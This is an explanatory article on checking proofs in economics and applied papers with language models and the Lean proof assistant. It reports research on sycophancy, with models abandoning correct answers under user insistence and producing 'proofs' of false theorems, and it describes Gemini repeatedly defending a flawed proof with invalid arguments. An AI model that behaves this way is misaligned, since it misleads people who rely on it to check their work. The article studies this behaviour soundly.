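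Narayana Kocherlakota's "Bubbles and Constraints on Debt Accumulation" (1992) contains a simpler mistake. The proof of its Proposition 4 assumes that if a sequence does not converge, its successive terms must keep differing by more than some fixed amount. The sequence sin(√*t*) is a counterexample. Its successive terms differ by less than 1/(2√*t*), which shrinks to zero, but the sequence keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. For example, its fall from almost 1 to almost −1 starting near *t* = 10,425 takes about 650 steps, none larger than 0.005. The proposition is true, and Kocherlakota and Toda published a correct proof in 2023.

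### The models' first answers

Toda uploaded each paper, asked about its key result, and challenged the answer, steering the model toward the flaw where necessary. He used Gemini 3.5 Flash (free), Claude Opus 4.8 ($20 a month), and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ($100 a month). For proofs, he typically began by asking, "Can you check the mathematical correctness of the proof of Proposition 4?"

The other two papers were "Asset Bubbles and Credit Constraints" by Miao and Wang (2018) and a paper on the distribution of wealth by Stachurski and Toda (2019). Toda and a co-author argue that Miao and Wang's paper uses "bubble" inconsistently and that its model has no bubbles in the usual sense. Miao and Wang have published a reply, so the expected answer is in dispute. For the 2018 paper, Toda wrote a longer prompt asking whether the model generates bubbles under the standard definition. In Stachurski and Toda's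 paper, the proof of Proposition 5 has a gap concerning continuity, which they closed in 2020 by strengthening their assumptions.

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the result | Endorsed the result, but flagged a different gap |
| Kocherlakota | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the logic, but called one step unjustified | Found the flaw |
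| Miao and Wang | Said the model has bubbles | Said it has none | Said it has none |
| Stachurski and Toda | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the proof | Found the main gaps |

(For the last paper Toda switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the smaller model had disappointed him.)

Toda's longest argument was with Gemini over Tirole's proof, which Gemini called "logically sound". When Toda asked why the interest rate had to converge, Gemini called his scepticism "completely justified" but defended the step using a stability assumption in the paper. Toda objected that the assumption applies only near the steady state. Gemini agreed, but replied with an argument that works only when the asset pays no dividends. When Toda pointed this out, Gemini restated the proof step by step. Toda finally described the flaw himself, explaining that capital might shrink to zero while the interest rate rises without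 limit. Gemini answered that capital cannot vanish because its return would become infinite as it shrank. This is wrong because the young buy capital out of their wages, which vanish too. Gemini accepted the flaw only after Toda uploaded the published correction.

Claude conceded after a few challenges but could not construct a counterexample. When given the production function from the correction, it calculated a counterexample that violated another of the proposition's assumptions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro recognised that the inference was unjustified after a single question about the faulty step, and several prompts later it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

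Toda also tested Refine, a commercial service that writes referee-style reports for $50 each, on Tirole's paper. The report listed only minor points, which he considered nitpicking. In the accompanying chat, Refine's replies acknowledged the gap after several exchanges and then gave a counterexample, though without all the details. The free version of ChatGPT made basic errors, such as assuming that a whole sequence converges because part of it does.

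Checking Kocherlakota's paper took less time. Gemini first defended the false claim about jumps, then withdrew it when Toda described a sequence that would disprove it, and gave sin(√*t*) as a counterexample. Claude gave the same counterexample after a challenge. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a similar one, sin(log(*t* + 1)), in its first answer. It also gave a correct proof of the proposition, and Toda considers this proof more elegant than his own.

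Toda states in the abstract that "no model located a true error without substantial human guidance". That is accurate for Tirole's paper but too strong for the whole set, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the flaws in Kocherlakota's proof and in Stachurski and Toda's from the opening prompt. Those prompts gave some help by naming the proposition to check. An auditor with a whole paper and no suspected error would have to ask about each result in turn.

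### Limits of the trial

Toda chose papers whose flaws he knew well, so he could steer the models better than an ordinary auditor could. Three of the four papers are about asset bubbles. He does not report rerunning any of the conversations, although models give different answers each time. His opening questions asked whether a proof was correct. In other tests, models found a larger share of errors when explicitly told to look for them, so their first answers to Toda may understate what they could find.

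Contamination may have improved ChatGPT's results. Toda regards Tirole's paper as the cleanest case, because the correction appeared in *Econometrica* only in May 2026 and he switched off ChatGPT's memory and web search. But he and Pham had posted a working paper in July 2025, and the current version of *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (2024) cites the counterexample and suggests that Tirole's proof may be incomplete. ChatGPT's counterexample used a different production function from the published one, which suggests that ChatGPT worked it out, but the two functions are closely related. ChatGPT's clearest successes were the two proofs whose flaws it found unaided, but it could most easily have remembered those flaws, because the corrections had been public since 2020 and 2023. Contamination cannot explain the failures, because exposure to the correction to Tirole's paper should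 have made the flaw easier to find.

The models are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra did far better on MathErrataBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the ChatGPT model Toda used. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of his experiments with newer models. A rerun on the same papers would be hard to interpret because all the corrections are now public. A better test would use errors that became public after a model's training ended, and would also include correct proofs.

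### Whether a concession is evidence of an error

Toda challenged only flawed papers, so his conversations do not show how the models would have responded to the same challenges about a correct proof. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model would have conceded even when the proof was correct, its concession is not evidence of an error.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject correct work when told it is wrong. It used 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. It gave 13 models correct solutions from a supposed student who insisted that the work was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution between 1.6% (Gemini 4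 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models Toda used, did so 25.5% of the time.

How strongly a concession indicates an error depends on how often the model also concedes on correct steps. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a step is wrong, and the model always concedes when it is. If the model also concedes on 25.5% of correct steps, a concession raises the probability of an error to 50%. At 1.6% the probability rises to 94%, and at 50% only to 33%. The true rates for proofs in economics are unknown. Apostolakis and colleagues applied stronger pressure than Toda did, and they did not also ask about the same correct solutions neutrally, so pressure may not have caused some of the rejections.

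Models also accept false claims that they are asked to prove. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered theorems from mathematics competitions to make them false and asked models for proofs. The best model, GPT-5, gave a "proof" 28.5% of the time. On problems that called for a full proof, it did so 21% of the time when it could solve the original version and 47% when it could not. A model is thus more likely to accept a false claim when the mathematics is hard for it, which is also when an auditor most needs help. The wording of the request also mattered. Even a small model, Qwen3-4B, disproved most of the false statements when asked to. An auditor can therefore ask for a proof in one session and a refutation in another.

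Newer models do much better, though progress is uneven. Several of the same researchers now run MathArena, which tests models on claims that recent papers have refuted. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses to the August questions. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. But Gemini 4 Argon, the model that resisted the engineering students best, scored between 40% and 54% on three monthly editions, while a program that always declined to answer would score 67%. A model can therefore be good at defending correct work but poor at rejecting false claims. MathArena includes no follow-up messages from users, so it does not measure how models respond when a user argues back.

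A good checker should change its answer when a user raises a valid point, but not when the user merely insists. Toda's question about capital shrinking to zero raised a point the model could check. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how four small open-weight models responded to pressure and to evidence. When the user merely suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers on average. When given a note with relevant evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. In one case, it lowered the rate of unjustified changes by 33 percentage points and the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points. A model that never changes its answer under pressure may therefore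 also fail to change it in response to a valid objection.

The written work behind a changed answer helps show whether the model found an error or gave in to pressure. In arithmetic tests, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that one commercial model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out a new calculation. A new calculation doesn't prove that there was an error, as Claude's invalid counterexample to Tirole shows. But anyone can check a counterexample without trusting the model. The function sin(√*t*) keeps oscillating while the differences between its successive values shrink to zero, which would refute the claim about jumps even if the model had offered it only to please Toda.

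Challenging every answer as a precaution can do harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a simple rule, tested on small models. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and *g* the share of right answers that it overturns. A challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ag*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *g*). If challenges correct 60% of wrong answers and overturn 15% of right ones, the threshold is 80%. A checker that judges 94% of steps correctly, as in the invented example at the start, would fall to 83.5% if the auditor challenged every verdict and accepted every change. The auditor should therefore challenge a verdict only where there is a specific reason for doubt, and put the same challenge to a step known to be correct for comparison.

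### Use by economists and journals

In *AI in Econometric Theory*, the economists Andrews and Mikusheva (2026) report that from 2025 models helped them check proofs, but were not particularly helpful for writing them until early 2026. By October, GPT-6 Astra had solved a problem they had repeatedly failed to solve since 2019, about two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating cause and effect from data. The model proved that, in an idealised setting economists often use to study the method, certain other estimators always have a lower average squared error, and it gave formulas for some of them. Andrews and Mikusheva carefully reviewed the proofs themselves, used AI to verify them, and supplied a version in Lean, a proof assistant.

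Their experience suggests Toda's "not yet" may already be out of date for the best models. It is weak evidence about auditing, though, because they do not report how many errors were found, how many were missed or how many were false positives. They are also experts in the subject, so they could judge the model's objections to their proofs far better than most auditors.

Journals have begun trying Refine, a tool already used by authors. Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, founded it with Yann Calvó López. It looks for errors in mathematics and empirical strategy and for unclear or inconsistent passages, according to *Modern AI for Economics Research*, Markus' Academy's summary of an online talk by Golub. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* reported in March 2026 that several of the five leading economics journals were experimenting with it. An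 editor at *Econometrica* ran Pham and Toda's comment through Refine after conditionally accepting it and asked them for feedback. Toda describes the report as sophisticated but partly incorrect.

Golub has said that Refine finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already examined. The figure comes from the company and depends on what counts as a problem. Toda's first Refine report on Tirole's paper could count as a success because it raised several issues, even though it missed the error that mattered. The economist John Cochrane, quoted by Kling in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*, ranked Refine's comments on his booklet about inflation with the best he had received in his career. His praise is evidence that Refine can give useful comments on a draft, but not that it can find a false proposition.

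Toda argues that a competent person with a model like ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would probably check a theory paper better than a typical referee. As far as he could tell, none of the ten referees and advisers who assessed his 2019 paper at four journals had read the proof. His trials only partly support this claim, because the person working with the models already knew where the errors were. In a fair comparison, referees and model users would check the same unfamiliar papers.

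If journals use such tools, referees may also change what they do. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, points out that if reviewers know in advance what an AI report will cover, it can affect what they investigate even if they receive it only after submitting their reviews. If referees stop reading proofs because they expect software to check them, an error like Tirole's could get less scrutiny. Gans suggests that journals randomly choose which reviewers receive the AI's assessment and compare how much they disagree.

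Guides for theorists now recommend having models challenge each other's work. Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026), with two Princeton theorists, advises using a model as a hostile referee and always checking a proof in a different session from the one that wrote it. A third session can judge between the two. Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) tried a version of this on a problem about university grading, with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing results and OpenAI's Codex trying to refute them. The two models caught three of their own false claims. A model working alone produced the most polished but least verified text.

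Koren tried only one problem and warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified. In April 2026, Weinhold, an applied economist, used two models to write proofs of two theorems and a third model to try to find errors in them. The proofs survived several rounds of this checking, but no human mathematician had reviewed them. Agreement between models is better evidence than one model's approval of its own work, but Gemini and Claude both accepted the flawed proofs by Tirole, Kocherlakota, and Stachurski and Toda when first asked.

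## Checking with a proof assistant

A proof assistant gives stronger evidence that a proof is valid than agreement between language models does. Most recent work uses Lean, a free proof assistant, and Mathlib, a large library of theorems that volunteers have proved in Lean. Language models can now write most of the Lean code, but somebody still has to check that the theorem Lean accepted is the one in the paper.

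### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The definitions fix the meaning of each symbol, and a statement gives a theorem's premises and conclusion. The proof is a series of commands, which Lean expands into a complete logical argument. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of that argument. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on the website of the software company noze, explains that the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

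The predator model needs two definitions, one for the growth rate and one for the steady prey density *N*\*:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def growth (a h e m N : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  e*a*N / (1 + a*h*N) - m

noncomputable def Nstar (a h e m : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  m / (a*(e - m*h))
```

The symbol ℝ means that the inputs and the result are real numbers. The word "noncomputable" tells Lean that it need not turn the definition into a program that runs. The next lines state and prove that the prey density is positive:

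```lean
theorem Nstar_pos (a h e m : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hm : 0 < m) (hc : m*h < e) :
    0 < Nstar a h e m := by
  unfold Nstar
  exact div_pos hm (mul_pos ha (sub_pos.mpr hc))
```

The second line contains three labeled premises, and the third line is the conclusion. The proof replaces `Nstar` with its formula. It then uses the premise *mh* < *e* to show that *e* − *mh* is positive, so its product with *a* is positive, and so is *m* divided by that product. `div_pos`, `mul_pos` and `sub_pos` are theorems in Mathlib.

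A separate theorem shows that the population is steady at this density:

```lean
theorem Nstar_steady (a h e m : ℝ)
    (ha : a ≠ 0) (he : e ≠ 0) (hc : e - m*h ≠ 0) :
    growth a h e m (Nstar a h e m) = 0 := by
  have h1 : Nstar a h e m * (a*(e - m*h)) = m :=
    div_mul_cancel₀ m (mul_ne_zero ha hc)
  have h2 : 1 + a*h*Nstar a h e m ≠ 0 := fun h0 =>
    he (by linear_combination (e - m*h)*h0 - h*h1)
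  rw [growth, sub_eq_zero, div_eq_iff h2]
  linear_combination h1
```

Here `h1` multiplies *N*\* by its denominator to get *m*, and `h2` shows that the denominator of the growth rate is not zero. The last two lines clear the fraction and check the remaining algebra. An auditor who trusts the kernel needs to read only the definitions and the statement.

An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, and every theorem that relies on the unfinished one has the same gap. An author can also declare a claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof or warning. The command `#print axioms Nstar_steady` reveals both. For a finished proof, it should list no axioms other than the standard `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The article by noze also warns about `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler,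 so the reader must trust much more software than the kernel.

Authors can automate the check of which axioms a proof uses. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project that tests which axioms each of its 56 definitions and theorems uses. If a later edit adds an axiom, the test fails.

### Conditions and division by zero

The two theorems need different conditions. `Nstar_steady` requires only that *a*, *e* and *e* − *mh* are nonzero, so it also covers negative prey densities. `Nstar_pos` requires *mh* < *e*, and an author who omits this condition cannot prove the step that needs *e* − *mh* to be positive.

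The paper harmlessly omits some of the conditions that Lean requires. If *e* = 0, the formula gives *N*\* = −1/(*ah*), and the growth rate's denominator becomes zero, so Lean requires the premise *e* ≠ 0. A biologist would hardly bother to state it, since predators that never reproduce cannot have a steady population.

Division by zero can mislead readers because Lean does not treat it as an error. Every Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib defines *x*/0 as 0. This cannot make a false Lean statement provable, but it can make a true Lean statement mean something odd. Suppose a paper claims that the formula gives a valid prey density whenever *mh* ≤ *e*, and somebody translates this as follows:

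```lean
theorem Nstar_nonneg (a h e m : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hm : 0 < m) (hc : m*h ≤ e) :
    0 ≤ Nstar a h e m := by
  unfold Nstar
  exact div_nonneg hm.le (mul_nonneg ha.le (sub_nonneg.mpr hc))
```

The proof is valid, but the theorem can mislead. With *a* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4, the steady prey density is 1,580 at a death rate of 0.79 and 15,980 at 0.799, and it grows without limit as the death rate approaches 0.8. At 0.8, *e* − *mh* is zero and Lean's value for *N*\* is 0. A reader who reads the theorem literally would conclude that these predators need no prey, when no amount of prey would be enough.

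Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the auditor should look at every division in a Lean statement and find the premise that rules out a zero denominator. Mathlib also defines the square root of a negative number and the logarithm of 0 as 0. If the author declares two quantities as natural numbers, as they might for counts of people or animals, 2 − 3 is also 0.

### Statement faithfulness

The kernel checks a proof against the Lean statement and has no access to the paper. The main weakness of the method is therefore that the kernel cannot check statement faithfulness, which is whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the statement in the paper.

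A theorem is worthless if its premises include its conclusion. If `Nstar_steady` had the extra premise `(hs : growth a h e m (Nstar a h e m) = 0)`, its proof would be just `hs`, and Lean would accept it. The command `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem, because it lists axioms but not a theorem's premises, so an auditor has to check both. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which formalises a theory of choice under risk, also distinguishes axioms from premises.

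Contradictory premises are harder to notice. Suppose the translator wants `Nstar_pos` to cover a range of death rates, and replaces the premise *mh* < *e* with `(hc : ∀ d > 0, d*h < e)`, which requires *dh* to be less than *e* for every positive death rate *d*. If another premise makes *h* positive, no value of *e* can satisfy this, because *d* can be arbitrarily large. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean will accept proofs that *N*\* is positive and that it is negative.

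The remedy is to prove that at least one case satisfies all the premises. For the original theorem, the values *a* = 0.1, *e* = 0.4, *h* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.2 satisfy them. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) does this for a system of economic axioms by constructing an example that satisfies all of them and having the kernel check it. The example has to be infinite because one axiom requires every moment in time to have a successor.

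A proof can also be about the wrong object. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains many unproved conjectures, and a Google DeepMind team used AI to translate 492 of them into Lean. In August 2026, Adamczewski told a mailing list of sequence enthusiasts that the best language model had proved or disproved 147 of the 492 (*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, 2026). Within three hours, list member Antti Karttunen pointed out that the disproof for sequence A379240 was certainly false. An agent had confused A376418 with A129251, so the valid Lean proof did not address the conjecture in the encyclopedia.

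Another member found that the Lean version of a conjecture about all positive integers also covered zero, and the model had disproved it by taking *n* = 0. An AI-written summary of the proof included a note that this did not refute the original conjecture, but the benchmark still counted it as a disproof. Both mistaken results had cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski advised the list to distrust any conjecture that a model had settled for under $5. Similarly, in an audit, if a paper's difficult theorem has a three-line Lean proof, the Lean statement probably differs from the one in the paper.

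In an audit, the translator may also correct the paper by accident. Suppose a paper prints the flipped sign, *m*/(*a*(*e* + *mh*)), and a language model writes the correct, standard formula in Lean instead. The proof will go through, and the audit will miss the error. The auditor can guard against this by copying each formula exactly as printed and letting the proof fail.

Careful projects make many of these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements, mostly about research mathematics. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, yet the project has had to fix 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. In at least 83% of these cases, the original text was accurate and explicit, and the translation was at fault. The 291 are only the errors somebody has noticed, so they do not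 give an error rate. More than half of the statements concern number theory and combinatorics, where papers usually state their conditions. Applied papers leave more conditions to the surrounding prose or to the reader, so their statements may be harder to translate correctly.

The project has two safeguards that an auditor can copy. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition, and such tests and other basic facts make up 36.4% of the collection. For the predator model, one test would be that `Nstar 0.1 0.5 0.4 0.2` equals 20/3, the paper's 6.67. A definition with the flipped sign would fail this test. The project also runs automated provers that try to prove and disprove the statements, including those mathematicians have not settled. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement was translated badly.

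### EconCSLib and its review dashboard

The most detailed account of translation errors in an applied field is *EconCSLib* (2026), by Nikhil Garg, an operations researcher at Cornell Tech. Garg used GPT-5.5 to formalise papers on subjects such as auctions, school admissions, ride-hailing prices and online ratings, and wrote none of the Lean code himself. By July 2026 the resulting library contained 20 complete papers, 14 of them his own, and 4 partial ones.

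Garg reports that errors and imprecision in the translation were the most common problem. The model sometimes listed a claim among a theorem's premises instead of proving it, or assumed an intermediate step. In early attempts, the meaning of a term could also change from one statement to the next, which comparing single statements did not catch.

Garg's workflow puts everything a reviewer needs into one short file, which contains the paper's definitions and theorem statements but no proofs. One model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation without seeing the paper. Another checks whether the translation is equivalent to the original. A further check covers how the statements fit together. These models all belong to the same family as the one that wrote the Lean code, and he acknowledges that they may make the same mistakes.

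A dashboard shows the paper's statement beside the Lean version, the translation back from Lean and the model's verdict, and a person can record whether the statements match. By July, people had reviewed 10 of the 704 statements in the complete papers, all in the same paper, and had marked 2 as uncertain. The label "formalized" in this library therefore means that Lean accepted the proofs and a language model approved the translation.

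Adding reviewers would not solve the problem if they could not read Lean. Garg gives the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method of choosing between uncertain options, and admits that he cannot easily tell whether it is right. A theorem can also depend on definitions elsewhere in the library. One of his examples concerns a convex function, so a reviewer has to trust the library's definition of "convex" or look it up.

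Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) run a separate project, also called *EconCSLib*, in which a human expert writes the main definitions and statements and a language model helps with the proofs. This is slower but gives other people more reason to trust the shared definitions. Axiom Math, a startup, combines the two approaches in its formalisation of an algebraic geometry textbook. According to its *Stacks Project in Lean*, a person has checked the code in one part of the library against the book, while AI-written code in another part still needs that review. Lean has checked the proofs in both parts. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, another AI-written collection, warns that people still need to verify its translations.

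### What formalisation has found

Garg found no fatal errors in the papers he formalised, but he did find small mistakes, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. The model found new proofs for those theorems. One paper on recommendation systems appears to have left out a factor of 2 in a bound, although the corrected bound is still strong enough for the paper's result. Another claimed that a variance strictly decreases, which is false when the probability of a good rating is 0 or 1 because the variance is already zero. These ordinary errors in routine derivations had survived peer review. Garg does not count the errors, so his findings don't give an error rate, and most of the papers are by one author and his colleagues.

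A better-known finding concerns a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities and then learn different facts. If their new probabilities for some event *E* are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

The proof is short. Let *C* be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. *C* divides into several cases according to what Ann has learned. In each of these cases, her probability for *E* is the same number *p*, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of *E* given *C* is a weighted average over the cases, so

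P(*E* | *C*) = *p*.

The same argument for Bob, whose probability is *q*, gives P(*E* | *C*) = *q*. Hence *p* = *q*.

*Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune* in June 2026, reported that Axiom Math's software had flagged a gap, an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. The article does not identify the assumption, and its headline is misleading because Aumann's theorem still holds. The paper behind the report is *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally* (2026), by Ruize Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang. The accompanying repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains a complete Lean proof of the theorem and a proof of a version in which people only need to believe things with high probability.

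It is unclear whether economists learned much from this. In a discussion below his *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what the formalisation had revealed that people did not already know, since the need for a common prior had been clear for half a century. A reader replied that the proof needs less than that, because Ann and Bob only have to agree on the probability of *E* given *C*. This is correct, but the proof above shows that Ann's value for that probability is *p* and Bob's is *q*, so requiring them to agree on it amounts to assuming the conclusion that *p* = *q*.

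The work on Aumann's theorem was the first public result of EconLib, a library of economic theory that Axiom Math is building with Kominers, an economist at Harvard. Kominers hopes it will make economists state their assumptions more precisely, for example in the models behind the statistics in merger guidelines. An auditor should not assume that a proof is wrong because it could not be formalised, although Carina Hong, Axiom Math's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that Lean users have a saying: "Every time a proof cannot be formalized, the proof is wrong." Garg could only partly formalise four papers in July because Lean's libraries lacked results they needed, and he reports no error in them. In another of his papers, the model wrote long, unnecessary proofs because it did not take into account that the paper's assumptions already prevented a denominator from being zero.

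The closest example of a missing condition in applied work comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists use actor-critic algorithms to model how dopamine helps an animal learn which of its actions led to a reward. In these algorithms, the critic predicts future rewards and the actor changes its behaviour according to the critic's errors. Papers in the field often cite a mathematical theorem to show that the learning converges. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* shows that the theorem is false as people usually state it. The usual version omits the assumption that the learned quantities stay bounded, and without it they can grow without limit.

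For example, suppose a rule starts with a number *x* and repeatedly subtracts *x*³/10, then *x*³/11, then *x*³/12 and so on, each time using the current value of *x*. Every step is toward zero. If *x* starts at 1, the next values are 0.9, 0.83 and 0.79, and they continue to shrink. If *x* starts at 5, the next values are −7.5, 30.9 and −2,416, because each step overshoots zero by more than the last. A convergence theorem that assumes bounded values does not cover the second case, but someone who remembers only the theorem's conclusion would expect both sequences to converge.

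Yang used Kairos, a system of several AI agents, to check the corrected theorem in Lean. Of the 17 results, 12 have complete proofs, 2 rely on axioms that a companion library proves, and 3 are counterexamples. The counterexamples refute the version that people repeat, but they don't cast doubt on a version that includes the assumption. They also don't show that any particular dopamine model is wrong, since its quantities may well stay bounded. Anyone using such a model would have to show that they do.

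In particle physics, *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports an error in an earlier paper's stability argument. The formalization work that exposed the error did not use AI extensively.

### Cost and coverage in late 2026

Formalising a theoretical paper costs far more than having a language model review it. By early June, Garg had used $16,416 worth of computing at list prices on 13 finished papers and about 5 unfinished ones, or roughly $900 to $1,300 per paper, while a Skepthical review cost $2.41. Garg actually used a subscription that normally costs $200 a month, which he received for free. Each paper took about a week of its allowance, or around $50 at the normal price. He points out that this price is possible only because OpenAI heavily subsidises such subscriptions. These figures exclude the time of a person who can read Lean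 and check the statements.

The work needed to formalise a paper depends heavily on what the library already contains. In July the formalisation of a paper on ride-hailing prices had 142,948 lines of Lean, much of it to define probabilities for continuous quantities. A classic paper on stable marriages needed only 388 lines of its own, because the shared library already covered most of the subject. A routine derivation usually takes little work. The definitions and two main theorems for the predator model take about 25 lines, and the auditor will probably spend more time comparing them with the paper than a language model spends writing them.

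Applied fields have much less formalised work to build on than pure mathematics. In November 2026 Axiom Math announced, in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a formalisation of about 7,500 pages of algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines of code. Garg's library, now called *Applied Modeling Lib*, has 2.4 million lines and covers 38 papers in full and 3 in part.

In economics, most formalised work concerns voting, matching, auctions and the theory of rational choice. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), for example, formalises von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a person's choices between gambles maximise expected utility. Garg's library has also added game theory and the economics of queues. Its list of contents includes no macroeconomics or econometrics, so someone auditing a model of inflation or a regression estimator would have to write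 many of the definitions from scratch.

For statistics, the library covers Bayesian updating, order statistics, random processes and much of machine learning theory. Its list of topics omits regression, hypothesis tests and sample-size formulas, which are the methods most applied papers use. Garg notes that Lean is better suited to discrete mathematics than to continuous probability. But the gaps are closing quickly. In July, two of his papers were incomplete because Lean had no suitable results on Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random times, or on an optimisation method that takes random steps. The library now lists both subjects.

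Work with proof assistants on dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules, has concentrated on learning algorithms. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves in Lean that two of the oldest such algorithms converge. According to an earlier version of the paper, the related library Optlib covers several optimisation methods but not randomness. Prytula (2026), in *Global attractors and fast-slow reduction for finite-state actor-critic mean dynamics*, formalises results on the long-run behaviour of some actor-critic systems, including a way to simplify systems in which some quantities change much faster than others. Biologists use similar simplifications, but a theorem about one class of algorithms doesn't apply to a model of the heart. Someone checking such a model could use Lean to verify a steady state or a simplified equation, but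 would need ordinary simulation software to reproduce the graphs.

These libraries will grow, but size alone will not make them useful to an auditor. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven leading members of the Lean community support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. In applied work, if a library's definition of a standard concept is slightly wrong, every later paper that uses it may inherit the mistake, and Lean will still accept the proofs.

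Authors can make such mistakes easier to find by publishing a short list of the main statements. When OpenAI released ten new mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it included a file that gives the name, location and axioms of twelve main theorems. As noze points out, a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to compare instead of a 249-page document. For an applied paper with three propositions, the reader would have only three statements to compare, along with the definitions they use.

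### What a proof assistant cannot judge

The theorems about the predator model hold for any parameters that satisfy their premises, so they are no evidence that *a* is 0.1 for any real predator, or that a predator's feeding rate depends on prey density the way the model assumes. An ecologist has to settle both questions with observations.

Wrong inputs cause the same difficulty in simpler calculations. Lean would have rejected the multiplication error in the black plastic study. But it would have accepted the intake of 34,700 nanograms as an input, because nothing in the comparison with the reference dose shows that the authors had misread the formula used to calculate that intake.

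Lean also does not check a paper's prose unless somebody translates it into Lean. A Lean proof that the monopolist passes on half of a tax would include the straight demand line among its premises, and it would still pass if the paper's discussion dropped that premise. An auditor can test the broader claim by removing the premise from the theorem and seeing that the proof fails. Many conclusions in policy papers are too vague for this. For example, "The tax would modestly raise prices" has no exact translation until somebody decides what "modestly" means.

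Disagreements are often about whether a model fits the world. Brian Albrecht, an economist who works on antitrust policy and often uses Lean, told Lichtenberg that the big disputes in antitrust cases are about which products belong to the same market and which companies compete with each other, not about proving results in a model. He does not think AI can formalise those questions yet.

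## Deciding what a flag or a clean report is worth

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true. Other checkers miss some errors and flag some correct steps, so a flag or a clean report only changes the probability of an error. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability from the checker's recall (the share of errors it catches), how often it flags correct steps, and how likely an error was before the check.

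### Bayes' rule applied to a paper

Suppose a fraction *p* of steps are wrong, and a checker flags a fraction *r* of the wrong steps (its recall) and a fraction *f* of the correct ones. The probability that a flagged step is wrong, which is the checker's precision, is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The probability that a step is wrong although the checker passed it is

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

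If the steps are independent, a paper of *n* steps with a clean report still contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

As an illustration, suppose a paper has 40 steps with a 1% error rate per step, and the checker has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 2% per step. Nobody has measured these rates for applied papers. On average, the paper contains 0.4 errors, and the checker flags 0.3 errors and adds about 0.8 false flags (40 × 0.99 × 0.02), so its precision is about 27%. The paper has a 33% chance of containing an error before the check (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and about a 10% chance after a clean report.

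With these inputs, only a third of papers would get a clean report, and 55% of papers without errors would get at least one flag. A paper with at least one flag would have a 45% chance of containing an error, though not necessarily at the flagged step.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Flag is right | Error in paper, before check | Error in paper, after clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
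| None | 27% | 33% | 10% |
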